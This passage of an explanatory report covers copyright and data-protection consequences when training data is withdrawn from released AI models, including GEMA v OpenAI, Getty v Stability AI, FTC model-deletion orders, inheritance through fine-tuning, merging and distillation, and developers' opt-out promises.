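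In the running example, the news site mostly wants the developer to stop using its articles, and leaving them out of the next model trained from scratch would do that. The resident's problem is more urgent if the model can repeat the quotation, so the developer should test for that first, filter the quotation from outputs on its own service, and try approximate unlearning on the passage before releasing another version. It should then repeat the test on the new version after compressing it and after fine-tuning it on unrelated text.

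## Models already released: legal status and descendants

Whether copyright law requires a developer to change a released model depends mainly on whether the weights contain a copy of the withdrawn work. Copyright owners control the making and distribution of copies. If the weights contain a copy of a 2021 article, everyone who downloads the model copies the article again, so the owner's objection can still matter years after training. Otherwise, there is no further copying for the owner to stop.

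Two courts ruled on this question in November 2025, a week apart, and reached opposite results.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" among them. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, because users could get long passages nearly word for word by asking simple questions.

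MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that the models could reproduce the lyrics without internet access, which showed that the words came from the weights and not from a web page. The judges also looked at the probabilities that the models assigned to each next token of the lyrics, which were often close to 100 percent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. A model that had learned only the general patterns of German pop songs would have spread the probability over many words.

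The court treated creating the training data, training the model and using the finished model as separate phases. It accepted that the European text and data mining exception covers the first phase, but held that the exception doesn't cover memorised lyrics, because a lasting copy inside a finished model no longer serves any analysis.

GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information from OpenAI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It lost a smaller claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

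Commentators disagree about what the ruling means for training that leaves no memorised text in the model. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) reads it as putting the whole training phase outside the exception, while Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads it as allowing training as long as the model does not memorise. The second reading fits the court's reasoning better, because the court objected to the copy that stayed in the model.

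Either way, the ruling makes the date of an opt-out almost irrelevant to memorised text. If the mining exception never covered the copy in the weights, a publisher who opted out in June 2024 has the same claim over that copy as one who never opted out.

In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose software generates songs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the case concerned six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable copy. They also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Suno had obtained the songs by getting round YouTube's download restrictions,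 so the case is a poor guide to disputes over training on a news site that anyone could read.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its training claims because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. The remaining copyright claim was *secondary infringement*, which means dealing in the UK with an article that the dealer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy.

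UK copyright law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's pictures to make it. In the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. She relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which was an infringing copy only for the short time it held the copied program. Stable Diffusion's final weights had never held any of the pictures. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, and found it irrelevant that Stability had stored copies of the pictures while developing the model.

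She also made findings in case a higher court disagreed with her. Downloading the model to a British computer would count as importing it, and such downloads were "perhaps running into millions". Using the model through Stability's website would not count, because the weights stayed on servers abroad. So if the weights were a copy, a developer who released them openly would be liable, but one who only hosted them would not. Okoń raises a related objection to European law in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, arguing that treating memorisation as infringement favours closed models over open ones.

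On 16 December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a new point on which reasonable lawyers could differ. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

### Do the rulings conflict?

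The two courts had different facts, so one judge could consistently rule that GPT-4 contained nine song lyrics and that Stable Diffusion contained none of Getty's photographs. GEMA showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce its lyrics. By the end of the London trial, the only question was whether a model that had never stored a copy could infringe because of the copying used to make it. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes that Getty's concessions at trial also affect what the Court of Appeal can decide.

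The two courts do conflict on what weights are. The High Court held that weights are not a copy, partly because they are learned patterns. The Munich court held that learned patterns are a copy if somebody can get the work back out of them. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, prefers the London approach and argues that the Munich judges stretched the meaning of "reproduction". But the High Court's own findings suggest that its description of weights is too general. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge found that early versions of Stable Diffusion often drew watermarks because they had memorised them, which helped Getty win part of its trade mark claim. A model that can store a watermark can presumably store a photograph too.

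The Munich test is easy to apply when a simple question produces the lyrics. Researchers have since recovered passages of novels from models, but only after training the models further. The court did not have to decide whether a text that takes that much effort to extract is "contained" in the weights.

The likely result in the running example is the same in both countries. A model trained on one local news article among billions of documents has probably not memorised it, so the news site would have no copyright claim against the model itself. If the model can repeat the resident's quotation, the quotation would count as a copy in Munich, but the resident does not own the copyright in the article and would still have to rely on data protection law. The Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the matter soon, because Szpunar advised it to reject the training questions in the Like Company case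 as inadmissible.

In 2024, a US federal judge let a group of artists proceed with the claim that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy, without deciding whether they were right. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. The second category might cover a model that reproduces a work verbatim.

### Orders to delete models, and orders to delete files

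The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies delete models without asking what the weights contain. It aims to stop a company from keeping what it built by breaking the law.

| Case | What the company had done | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collected Facebook users' data by deceiving them | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
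| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and face recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW International, maker of the Kurbo diet app (2022) | Collected children's data without their parents' permission | The data, and any models or algorithms built with it |
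| Amazon, over its Alexa assistant (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings and undermined parents' deletion requests | Certain recordings and inactive child accounts, but no models |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, a settlement between authors and the company (2025) | Downloaded books from pirate libraries | The downloaded files and copies made from them, but no models |

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, that training on their books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. This left the authors with a strong claim over the files and a weak one over the models. Anthropic then settled, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files within 30 days of the final judgment. The settlement covers only past conduct, and the authors kept any claims over what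 the models produce.

In none of these cases did a later withdrawal make earlier training wrongful. Cambridge Analytica and WW broke the rules when they collected the data, and Anthropic did when it downloaded the books. GEMA and Getty had never licensed their works to the developers, so they had no licence to withdraw.

Everalbum is the closest example of a company being ordered to delete models after users withdrew. Users had closed their accounts, and the company broke its promise to delete their photos. But the FTC's complaint was that the company had misled people about face recognition and deletion, not that closing an account made the earlier training unlawful. An honest company that had obtained clear consent, trained a model and then deleted the photos on request would not have faced that order.

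The Alexa order is the most useful precedent for people who change their minds. Once a customer asks Amazon to delete their voice or location data, the company may not use that data to create or improve any product. The duty applies to new products from the date of the request, as withdrawal of consent does under the GDPR.

Even an order to delete a model binds only the company that receives it. Everalbum and WW held their models themselves, but the developer in the running example published its weights in September 2025, so an order against it would not remove the copies others have downloaded. Okoń also notes that nobody can selectively remove memorised content from a model. A court that wants one song removed may therefore have to choose between accepting an output filter and ordering the withdrawal of the whole model.

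### What descendants inherit

Companies that host models usually run old and new versions side by side for months, because customers build products on particular versions and object when these disappear. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. A developer may keep a model's weights after retiring it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists.

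A successor that continues from the old weights, as Apertus 1.5 did, inherits whatever the earlier training left in them.

Open-weight models spread further because people can download them. By December 2025 Stability had retired every version of Stable Diffusion at issue in the Getty case, but the downloaded copies still worked. People change such copies in three main ways, and each passes on something different to the new model.

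*Fine-tuning* starts from all the parent's weights. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights that adjust the model's output. Whatever the parent memorised from an article therefore remains intact, though the adjustments may make the model less likely to reproduce it.

*Merging* combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. It might seem to dilute what each one learned, but it doesn't dilute a shared ancestor. Suppose that two developers each fine-tune the model from the running example, and a third merges their versions, giving the second a share *s* between 0 and 1:

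```
first version  = original + change 1
second version = original + change 2

merged = (1 − s) × first version + s × second version
       = original + (1 − s) × change 1 + s × change 2
```

Merging shrinks both developers' changes, but the original weights remain at full strength, along with whatever the news site's articles contributed to them.

*Distillation* trains one model on the output of another. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples written by its R1 model to fine-tune several smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. These models got their starting weights from Qwen or Llama and their style of reasoning from R1. If the model being trained starts with fresh weights instead, it inherits no weights from another model, so a withdrawn passage can reach it only if the first model wrote that passage into the examples. This is unlikely for one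 news article, though facts and habits are passed on much more easily.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and those duties cover only the modification. A small firm that fine-tunes the developer's model therefore does not have to check whether the news site had opted out. Under the Munich reasoning, however, the same firm would be making its own copy of any lyrics or articles that the model had memorised, even if it did not know about them.

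### When the June 2024 opt-out could take effect

The running example shows how these delays add up. Suppose that the developer trains a successor in April 2026 and releases it that September.

| Which rule applies, and when | When the opt-out first affects the 2021 articles | First model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Collection-time rule throughout | Never, for the March 2021 copies | None, as long as builders use that snapshot |
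| Current-signal rule, when the group builds the dataset | January 2025, after 7 months | September 2025, after 15 months |
| Current-signal rule, but only when the developer starts training | April 2025, after 10 months | September 2025, after 15 months |
| Current-signal rule, first applied to a successor trained from scratch | April 2026, after 22 months | September 2026, after 27 months |
| Current-signal rule, first applied to a successor that continues from the old weights | April 2026, for the added text only | None |

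The collection-time rule still protects articles the news site published after June 2024. In the EU, a valid reservation could also protect the 2021 articles from a company that first downloaded the snapshot after that date.

The second and third rows end on the same date, but the developer's own check keeps the site's articles out of only one model. If the research group removes the articles from the dataset, they stay out of every model later trained on it.

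The last column gives the date of the first clean model, but people may keep using the old one after that. If the developer takes the hosted version of the old model offline six months after releasing the successor, that will happen in March 2027, 33 months after the news site changed its robots.txt. People who downloaded the open weights can keep using them indefinitely.

### Promises that developers can keep

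The most common promise is to leave withdrawn material out of future training. Stability AI made this promise in December 2022, when it agreed to let artists opt out of Stable Diffusion 3 through Spawning's website. Spawning counted about 80 million opted-out images by March 2023. Anthropic's promise about stored chats, the Bielik team's policy on reserved text and the Google-Extended token work the same way. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators specify how their works could be used. It aimed to have the tool ready by 2025 but missed that date.

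A promise to leave data out of the next model means much less if that model continues from old weights, so developers should say whether they mean the next model trained from scratch. They may be reluctant to, because that could commit them to an expensive training run on a schedule or leave people waiting with no date.

A developer can also publish the date on which it last checked for opt-outs, as Keller recommends. Most already publish a knowledge cut-off, the date of the newest training data, but a model with a cut-off of March 2025 could rely on robots.txt files from 2023. The Apertus team is the clearest example of a developer that publishes the date of its opt-out check, which is how outsiders know that version 1.5 reused an old list. Publishing this date takes almost no effort, and owners can compare it with their own records. It would work best together with a commitment to check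 again for each new model.

Retirement dates limit how long a hosted model keeps using withdrawn material. Anthropic lists the earliest date on which it may retire each current model and gives customers at least 60 days' notice. It does this to help customers plan, not for people who have opted out, and it can keep serving a model after the earliest date. A developer could set a deadline by promising to stop serving a model within, for example, a year of releasing a successor that honours newer opt-outs. Customers with stable products would object, and some would move to a competitor without such a promise.

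For open weights, the remaining option is to notify the people who hold copies. The model card for the first Apertus release advises users to download an output filter every six months. The filter is meant to reflect the deletion requests the team has received, but the card stated at release that no filter existed yet. The design is sensible because a small file can reach people who would never download a new model, although nothing forces them to install it.

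In Britain, secondary infringement depends on what the importer or distributor knew. If the Court of Appeal sides with Getty, a notice naming the works inside a model could give that knowledge to every firm that had built on the model. Lawyers might then advise developers to send vague notices or none. A filter that stores codes instead of titles and owners' names would reduce that problem.
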